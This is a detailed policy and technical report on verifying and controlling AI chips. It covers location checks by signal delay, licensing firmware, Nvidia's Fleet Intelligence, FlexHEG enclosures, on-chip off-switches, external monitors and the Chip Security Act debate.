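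IAPS worked through two cases using real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. From a data centre in Tokyo, the average one-way time was 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark and rules out China. From Shanghai it was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 4,848 km, so the chip could be in either Japan or China. IAPS would treat the failure to confirm that the chip is in Japan as a reason to investigate.

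The owner controls the network around the chip and can easily delay a reply, for instance by sending it on a detour. The delay widens the circle and can hide the chip's true location, but it cannot make the chip seem nearer, because the chip cannot sign the random number before receiving it and the landmark keeps the time. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore describes round-trip time as "one-sided evidence". A regulator can set a time limit and treat a late reply as a failed check. The owner then has to show that the chip is where it should be, although honest owners with slow connections will sometimes fail too.

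All this assumes that nobody has copied the chip's key. With a copy, someone could put an ordinary computer next to the landmark to sign the replies while the GPU ran anywhere in the world. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by measurable traits of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their early version re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. (The section "Can the chip's owner defeat attestation?" covers the theft of keys.)

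The signature must also come from the GPU itself. Most GPUs cannot run the network protocol, so the server's main processor has to relay the messages. An unsigned design paper, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, warns that the main processor must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. Otherwise the landmark might measure the distance to the processor while the GPU was somewhere else.

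The size of each circle also depends on the assumed signal speed. Light travels at about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so an owner with a radio or laser link could in principle beat the limit for fibre. A regulator could use the higher figure, which nobody can beat, but every circle would then be 50% wider. In the Tokyo example, the radius would grow to about 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai, so an honest chip would fail the check. IAPS tried the stricter rule on real timings and thought perhaps more than half of honest chips would fail this way.

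Calibration makes the estimates tighter but somewhat less secure. In the unsigned design, the landmarks first measure signal delays among themselves to learn how delay relates to distance on real networks. Each landmark then times about 20 exchanges with the chip and uses the fastest, because congestion only adds delay. The system combines the estimates from several landmarks and repeats the process over hours or days before it flags a chip. The paper cites research that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks.

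A calibrated system, however, relies on replies taking ordinary routes. An owner who leases dark fibre, which is spare cable without other traffic, can return a reply faster than an ordinary route would allow, so the chip appears closer than it is. Delaying replies to only some landmarks can also shift the estimate. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. The plain 200 km rule avoids both problems because it gives only a maximum distance, not a position within the circle.

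Verifying a chip's location near a border remains difficult under either method. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is only about 100 km from Gdansk, in Poland. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive the chip's signed reply within one millisecond, including the time the chip took to sign it. A much slower reply would be enough for a chip in Australia or Western Europe, far from any restricted country.

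Low cost is a large part of the appeal. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark network at between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is for 500 servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which also reports a successful demonstration on H100s using servers rented from Google. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* recommends the same combination of chip identity and trusted servers, though GeoComply sells location checks and so has a financial interest in the recommendation.

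Chips cannot respond to landmarks while packed in crates, so delay-based checks reveal little about the period between export and installation, when smugglers often divert chips. Avellar and Grunewald would use the checks as an initial warning, and send inspectors or request live video when a result looks wrong. They also suggest a registry of where each chip should be, so that officials can check the results against it.

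### Licences that run out

A location check only produces information, and someone still has to act on it. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless its owner keeps obtaining signed permission to use it, so a regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had failed a location check. Bill Foster, a US congressman, proposed both measures in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025). He is also a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported chips (see "The case against requiring controls in chips").

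Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version simple enough to deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that a regulator signs. It names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100. The chip would use the licence as follows:

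1. After secure boot, the firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence already used, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
2. If it finds no valid licence, the chip reports an error and does no computation.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
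4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The chip needs no network connection, because its owner can email the regulator a list of chip identities and load the licences that come back. A smuggled chip would keep running until its licence ran out, and the smuggler would then have to deceive the regulator to get another. In an emergency, the regulator could stop chips by declining to renew their licences, although owners who had saved up licences could keep their chips running for longer. Petrie suggests that, before issuing new licences, regulators ask for signed proof that the old ones have been used.

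The most obvious way to get around the scheme is to reinstall the old firmware. Secure boot alone would accept it, because it carries the manufacturer's signature. Rollback protection is meant to prevent this. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept, in memory where that number can only go up, and the owner has to raise the number when installing the new firmware. Petrie wants the attestation report to include the number so the regulator can check it.

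Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation, and Petrie infers from this that the chip has the essential hardware. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough, in which case the scheme could need new chips. Much of the case for a firmware-only version depends on whether this protection is adequate, which can't be determined from public documents.

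Storage is another limit. To stop owners from using a licence twice, the chip must keep a permanent record of the licences it has used. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner can restore an earlier copy of its contents. Petrie suggests eFuses, which a chip can blow but never repair, but guesses that only tens or hundreds may be free. At one fuse per weekly licence, 100 fuses would last less than two years. Longer licences would make the fuses last longer, but a regulator would then have to wait longer for an unlicensed chip to stop. Alternatively, the chip could generate a new random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs no permanent record, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

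An owner could also interfere with the wiring that counts clock cycles or disable the part that halts the chip. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences freely, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. Petrie concedes that a firmware-only scheme is open to physical attack, but expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

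Speed is the main reason to accept these weaknesses. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and about a year to deployment, compared with two to four years for new hardware. The licence format could stay the same, so a regulator could set up its approval process with the weaker chips and keep it when better ones arrived.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already collects signed reports from customers' GPUs through Fleet Intelligence, a free service it designed mainly for maintenance. Owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs can use the service by installing an open-source agent on each server. The agent measures power use, temperature, GPU utilisation, memory bandwidth, hardware errors and the health of NVLink and network connections, and streams the results to Nvidia's cloud. It can read the server's settings but not change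 them. Jacobs adds in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia cannot use the service to disable a GPU.

The agent also runs an integrity check, daily or on demand, by sending the GPU's signed report to Nvidia's attestation service. Only some GPU generations support this check (see "What can be added to chips already installed").

The service therefore mixes two kinds of evidence:

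| Information | Where it comes from | Cryptographic proof? |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine | Signature from a key in the chip | Yes |
| Its firmware and configuration match Nvidia's records | Signed measurements, checked against manifests | Yes |
| Power, temperature, workload and errors | Readings by the agent on the owner's server | None described |
| The site where the GPU is installed | The "compute zone" in which the owner enrolled the server | None described |

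A compute zone is a group of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. Nvidia's account of the service does not mention timing the GPU's replies, but the company has worked on the idea. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, citing Reuters, describes an optional feature that would estimate a chip's rough location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary service, and Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the service. The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about the company's chips reaching China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands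 chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia says the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The published design supports the identity claim better than the location claim. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* is more cautious about location, saying that providers must supply additional information about where their products are. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify location. Nvidia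 also has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Even so, the requirement could make some known tricks harder. A replica server with a copied sticker cannot produce a signed report, so a daily check of every enrolled GPU would expose it. But a real server moved to another country could keep passing the integrity check over the internet, with its compute zone unchanged. Nvidia would also have to time the signed replies to detect the move.

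## The case for new, purpose-built security hardware

The checks described so far all depend on security hardware that Nvidia built for commercial customers. Some researchers think this hardware is not strong enough for verification between rival states, and that governments will need equipment designed for the purpose.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for purpose-built security hardware. After a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, the researchers judged that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust, mainly because the same chip would both run the workload and check it. Better security can then mean a slower chip or a later release, which chip companies have strong commercial reasons to avoid. The experts also said that hardware companies rarely ask leading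 security laboratories to attack their products. A flaw in a chip's permanent circuitry would be extremely expensive to fix, since replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

They overstate one criticism when they say that Nvidia's GPUs have no core reserved for security and use the broader-purpose GSP instead. The H100 also has the FSP and SEC2, which do mostly security work. They accept that existing features may prove secure enough.

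Even a well-built chip can be distrusted because of who designed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. Chinese and American inspectors could each suspect similar weaknesses in chips designed in the other's country.

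### What the new hardware would have to do

The most developed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), an idea of the researcher David Dalrymple. An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), set two conditions. Nobody should be able to defeat the mechanism without leaving the device permanently inoperable, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, also want every party to be able to inspect the design. Nvidia's current GPUs meet none of these requirements in full:

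| Requirement | Meaning | Nvidia's GPUs now |
|---|---|---|
| Open, auditable design | Any party can study the circuits and code, and check finished devices against them | Driver partly open; chip design and firmware closed |
| Resistance to tampering by a state | Opening the device leaves visible damage, or destroys its keys | Threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
| Jointly controlled rules | New rules need signatures from several parties | Nvidia alone signs the firmware |

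Joint control would use a "k of n" rule. The device computes a hash of the new firmware, checks each signature against its list of n authorised signers, ignores duplicates, and installs the update only if at least k signatures are valid. If five states held keys and four had to sign, no state could push through an update alone, and any two could block an update.

Rivals would also need to agree on a design. Aarne and Petrie suggest reviewing an existing one in detail, designing a new one together, or using two security processors, one from each bloc. With two processors, the device would lock unless their outputs matched, so a backdoor in only one of them would be useless. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

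Inspectors would then have to check that factories were following the design. If they take apart a random share p of finished devices, the chance of finding at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Taking apart one device in 1,000 would detect a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63 per cent of the time, but a batch of 100 only about 10 per cent. Random inspection is therefore more useful against a secret training run, which needs many compromised chips, than against the theft of a model, which may need only one.

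O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) show in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that much was still unsolved. Their report, from an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, covers four uses of such hardware: verifying claims about model training and use, showing which accelerators are connected in a cluster, checking location, and offline licensing. For clusters, they suggest encrypting the links between accelerators, which could also let a regulator limit how many work together.

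O'Gara and colleagues list several open problems, such as how to make the hardware resist physical attack by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states. It must also protect owners' trade secrets, work with many kinds of chip and network, and not cost too much or take too long to deploy. They say firmware or driver updates might be enough for some uses, without new chips. But because hardware takes years to reach the market, they want research to begin before governments know which rules they will need.

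### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe several versions of the FlexHEG hardware. The strongest would work roughly like this:

1. A sealed enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor, a small open-source computer that checks the accelerator's work.
2. An interlock sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. It lets the guarantee processor read this traffic and, if necessary, stop it.
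3. Before a job starts, the guarantee processors in different enclosures exchange encryption keys. Each one encrypts its accelerator's output so that only approved recipients can read it, which also establishes which accelerators are working together.
4. As the job runs, the software declares each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The guarantee processor recomputes a random part of the result to check the declaration.
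5. The guarantee processors combine their records and sign a short statement, for instance that a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The model and data stay private.
6. If the parties want enforcement as well as verification, the interlock blocks work that breaks the rules. It can also block all work when the owner has not installed a required update, perhaps every three months.
7. If sensors detect someone breaking into the enclosure, the device erases its keys and can permanently disable the accelerator.

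An existing GPU can attest to its firmware, but FlexHEG would also report on the workload the GPU runs. Its guarantee processor can treat the accelerator as a black box, so inspectors would not need to trust or fully understand Nvidia's design.

Counting operations across a cluster is difficult because accelerators pass results back and forth, and adding their totals can count the same operations twice. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two did only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a table F, with a separate count F(s) for every accelerator s, and send the table along with the data. An interlock that receives another table F′ updates each entry to max(F(s), F′(s)). The total is the sum of the entries, which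 here is 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000. For a million accelerators, the table would take about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still cheat by disguising the results of an earlier run as new training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors approve a hash of any large outside dataset, or that the device accept such data only after a long delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, chaining runs to reach 10²⁷ would take more than two years.

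Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. They multiplied the traffic, 900 gigabytes per second, by 75 operations per byte and divided by the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations the chip can do each second. The same method gives about 11 per cent for traffic to HBM, so a design that keeps the memory inside the enclosure and leaves it unencrypted would need much less computation. These figures estimate the computation needed for encryption, not how much it would slow a real training run.

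The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. A common design embeds a fine conductive mesh in the walls and monitors its resistance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. The device could disable the accelerator by discharging capacitors into it or by triggering thousands of tiny antifuses, which make permanent connections inside the chip.

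The enclosure has to fit around a chip that can give off 1,200 watts of heat. Air cooling needs openings, which an attacker could use, and liquid cooling needs pipes through the wall or a heat exchanger built into it. Repairs are also difficult because technicians ideally would never open the enclosure. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on about 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators in larger enclosures, although an attacker who opened one would gain access to several chips.

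The technology for such enclosures falls short of what FlexHEG requires. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 grade, and no one had publicly broken any of them. They still think a state could probably get into the best current enclosures, though they could not estimate the cost per device. A tamper-evident enclosure, which only has to show damage to a later inspector, would be easier to make. Petrie and Aarne expected a version based on seals and cameras to take one to three years. It could not stop a state that had openly decided to break its promises.

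Little of this hardware exists yet. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit. It was not meant to meet all the security requirements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still cited a rating of "low technological readiness" for on-chip mechanisms and a lack of working prototypes.

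Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which no longer looks achievable. They estimated that a major development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million, and thought deployment could take two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing designs. Otherwise, accelerator manufacturers would need one to four years to build the hardware into their chips, and older chips would stay useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started at the beginning of 2027, deployment would therefore finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

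A quicker version would put the guarantee processor in a replacement network card (see "What can be added to chips already installed" for how practical this is). The card would monitor traffic between servers directly, but would have to read the GPU's memory over PCIe to check work inside a server, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

The FlexHEG researchers have also given up part of the original idea. Dalrymple imagined devices that would enforce agreed rules automatically, without software bugs or any need to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot distinguish a search for software flaws to fix from a search for flaws to exploit, and nobody could justify fully trusting an untested device. Early devices would therefore need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors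 would need a register of their owners and locations. The researchers now treat verification without automatic enforcement as a main alternative.

### Thousands of off-switches inside the chip

A FlexHEG enclosure puts most of the protection around the accelerator, so someone who gets through it may be able to disable the guarantee processor. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the protection through the chip instead. Thousands of small security blocks would each control some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. To run the chip normally, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Each block works independently:

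1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and stops its part of the chip from working.
2. A circuit that produces random numbers generates a 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of states.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into the chip. If it is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
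5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

As with the random requests in firmware licensing, the nonces prevent the reuse of old licences and the chip needs no internet connection, but it needs new licences after every restart. The blocks store only a public key, so an attacker who scans the chip finds no secret to copy.

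Petrie estimates that the signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates and a whole block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Petrie gives no figures for power use or delay, but suggests placing blocks where extra signal delay would not slow the chip.

The design improves on firmware licensing mainly by having no single point of failure on the chip. An attacker might use a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply, to make one block accept a false licence, but would have to repeat this at thousands of places. Focused ion beams can physically edit circuits, but the most common kind is too coarse for the smallest features on modern AI chips. Petrie's main threat model is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock at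 least 10,000 chips. Defending against a state that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious goal.

Ten thousand identical blocks would still share any design flaw, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs. In one, which uses no cryptography, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. An attacker who had recorded 100 monthly licences would know at most half the bits and would need to guess about 25 unknown bits to forge the next licence. At one second per attempt, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year.

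As with firmware licensing, the authoriser's private key is a more obvious target for theft, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping copies in HSMs at several sites and using different keys for different batches of chips. The nonces could alarm operators of isolated data centres, because the chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data that might hide other information. A faulty block could also stop legitimate work.

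The off-switch is only a proposal, and Petrie reports no prototype or simulation. It would have to be built into a new chip design with the manufacturer's help, and the new chips would then take years to replace older ones. The basic version can't detect what a chip is computing, but Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular models or workloads.

### Checking from outside the chip

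Baker and colleagues prefer to keep some of the verification equipment separate from the accelerator. A device that only records network traffic or electric current can be much simpler than a GPU, so rivals could agree on an open design and take samples apart to check it. Its makers would not have to compromise on security to keep the accelerator fast.

One such approach is to repeat some of the work on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to secure. For a training run, a check might go as follows:

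1. During training, the operator saves copies of the weights at intervals and gives the inspector their hashes. These commit the operator to the copies without revealing them.
2. The inspector picks random segments of the run.
3. The operator loads the saved weights, code and data for those segments onto the cluster. The inspector supplies and guards the computers, while the operator controls what information leaves the room.
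4. The cluster repeats the training in each segment and compares the result with the next saved copy.

The match may be only approximate, because small differences in the order of calculations can change how a GPU rounds its results. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might exploit this tolerance by constructing false records that pass the test, and they list detecting such records as an unsolved research problem. Repeating declared work also cannot uncover work the operator has hidden, so an inspector needs some independent measure of what the data centre is doing.

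A network monitor could provide part of this. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one that records everything entering or leaving a data centre:

1. All links to the outside world pass through the monitor, which rewrites parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as unused header fields. It also sends messages out on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a signal too.
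2. The monitor computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspector. The operator keeps the contents.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the results agree.

If a fraction f of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks would find at least one 96 per cent of the time, regardless of the volume of traffic.

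Unlike a TEE, the monitor does not need a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the fibre, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and each side can watch the other's components. When the monitor needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one. The monitor then combines the two, so neither side can control the result and use it to send a secret message.

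Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could still hide information in a model's answers. They estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a short piece of text) could escape detection even with repeated computation. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully in use and the operator controls all the outputs. Software that gives exactly the same answer every time could greatly reduce the leak. The design also assumes that inspectors can rule out any other route out of the building, including radio signals and power lines. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but not to prevent the work itself.

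So far, the monitor exists only as a design and a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, but existing equipment already does similar processing at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

Electrical sensors could help detect hidden work inside the building, and some experimental evidence supports this. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used an external coil to record 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current during declared idle time and inference (running a finished model), and treated any other pattern as suspicious. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited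 training, including training disguised in five different ways.

The operator's declarations must be complete, however. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings of permitted work, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 per cent of the declared idle time. An inspector would notice this failure at once, but could not use the monitor until someone corrected the records. The experiment also tested only whether the method could distinguish training from idle time and inference. Where a treaty allows some training, inspectors would face the harder task of telling a permitted run from a forbidden one.

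## The case against requiring controls in chips

Nvidia, its trade association, some security specialists and the Chinese government have objected to mandatory controls in chips, but for different reasons. Some of their arguments apply only to controls that can switch chips off, such as licences and off-switches. Others apply even to a check that only reports a chip's location. The dispute is pressing because the US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to China or another country under a US arms embargo.

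### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, sponsors the act with Foster, a Democrat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to the Office of Bill Huizenga's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They faced significant opposition from the tech industry, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report reposted by the Office of Jim Banks. By November the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the act, although President Trump had not spoken in favour of it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

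On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed to be included in the final defence bill. Bloomberg reporter Eastland wrote on 4 December that Congress had yet to release or pass the bill.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains the full text of the act as Huizenga offered it for the House's defence bill in June. Eastland's sources say the final negotiations changed it only minimally, but the final dates and wording could differ from what follows.

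The act covers products in the existing US export-control categories for advanced chips, and close equivalents, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes central processors, network switches and chips inside the United States. The main duty applies when someone exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, so it apparently would not apply to a GPU that is already abroad and stays with its owner.

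The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, could accept several kinds of evidence:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

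The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" are assurances from people, not signed reports from hardware. A company can use them only if it keeps continuous, secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. If Commerce chose inspections or company statements, exporters could comply without changing the chip. Commerce could also vary the requirements by region and buyer.

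The timetable runs from the day the act becomes law:

| Deadline | If enacted in December 2026 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 2027 | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 2027 | Commerce proposes its rules |
| One year | December 2027 | The final rule is due, and exported chips need a mechanism |
| Two years, then yearly for three years | December 2028 to December 2031 | Commerce studies stronger mechanisms |
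| Two years after a study | December 2030 for the first study | Last date for Commerce to require what that study recommends |

The later studies would have to cover ways of preventing tampering and unauthorised use. For each method, Commerce would assess the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of new security flaws and how much someone would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. Commerce may require stronger mechanisms afterwards but doesn't have to.

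Parts of the Chip Security Act have become weaker. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March committee version, which required the final rule to make companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. In Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" that duty.

### Kill switches and new weaknesses

In a 2025 statement quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, Nvidia said, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argues that a function for disabling chips remotely is a weakness that others may exploit, even if its designers meant only a regulator to use it.

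A serious objection to licensing chips is that an attacker could halt them by disabling the regulator's signing system. If a million chips needed their licences renewed each week, disabling the system for a week would stop all of them, and the attacker would not have to break into a data centre. Longer licences would give the regulator more time to recover, but would also let smuggled chips run for longer. Petrie suggests keeping spare copies of the signing key at several sites, but this would give thieves more targets.

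The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the objection to the act. It cites the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip promoted by the US government in the 1990s that gave officials a way to listen in. The government repeatedly said Clipper was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw. Only one commercial phone included the chip.

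The Clipper comparison suits a mandatory off-switch better than a location check. Clipper was built to give outsiders access to private calls, whereas in a location check the GPU only signs a random number with a key it already holds. Someone who took over the trusted server could learn roughly where chips were, or report false results, but could not use the check to read a model's weights or stop a training run. However, any new firmware that handles outside messages can contain bugs, and a bug in a chip's security firmware might expose more than its location. TRT World, the Turkish broadcaster, reports that security specialists think developers can build location checks without compromising the chip or its customers' confidentiality.

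Supporters overstate the act's safeguards, however. The CAIS Action Fund says that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it may be read as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.) The act would thus not oblige Commerce to impose a kill switch, but this is not a ban, and the next clauses leave Commerce's other export-control powers untouched. The text also requires an explicit analysis of new vulnerabilities only in the later studies, not in the assessment that leads to the first rule.

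Nvidia also has some reason to worry about later legislation. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this plan, summarising an interview with MIT Technology Review. The kill-switch objection would apply much more directly to that bill than to the present one.

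### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said, according to Newsroom America, that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

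Nvidia's own products support Foster's view that tracking is feasible. The company had already demonstrated its delay-based location software in private, TRT World reports, and it is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds abroad. On 3 December, senators on the Banking Committee questioned Huang about smuggling and export compliance. In a statement after the hearing, the company promoted the service as a "new piece of technology", Eastland reports. Promoting the service to senators is hard to reconcile with the claim by Nvidia's trade association that tracking is infeasible.

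The complaint that location checks are untested is fairer. Nvidia has shown that it can monitor cooperative customers, but smugglers would try to cheat, and no one has run location checks for years on a large fleet whose owners had reason to cheat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law calls location verification unreliable and ineffective at scale. The act partly addresses this concern by requiring only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. The Commerce Department could begin with inspections while it tests location checks.

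That flexibility could also lead to weak enforcement. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the act asks for "periodic" inspections but does not say they must be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Before Huang's hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren described the act as requiring a tag on every chip that leaves the country, but Commerce could satisfy the text with inventories instead of tags.

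Even an accurate location check would miss remote access, an important route to the chips. In his opening statement, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A GPU in Malaysia would pass every location check while someone in China trained a model on it. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would look for ways to detect illegal access as well as diversion, but the requirement itself covers only diversion. Congress is addressing remote use separately through the AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package.

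### Buyers who go elsewhere

*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that some industry groups fear the act would hurt American sales abroad, and also reports a letter from companies that reject this concern. A lawful customer might prefer a chip that does not report to a foreign company, especially if a rival offers something nearly as good.

The act's sponsors argued in their original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Bill Huizenga, 2025), that better detection of smuggling would allow looser export rules and larger shipments to partner countries. For instance, officials might approve more sales to Malaysia or Indonesia if they could tell when chips moved on to China. But Huizenga's June text doesn't guarantee exporters anything in return. Commerce must pass on any recommendations it has for looser rules, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

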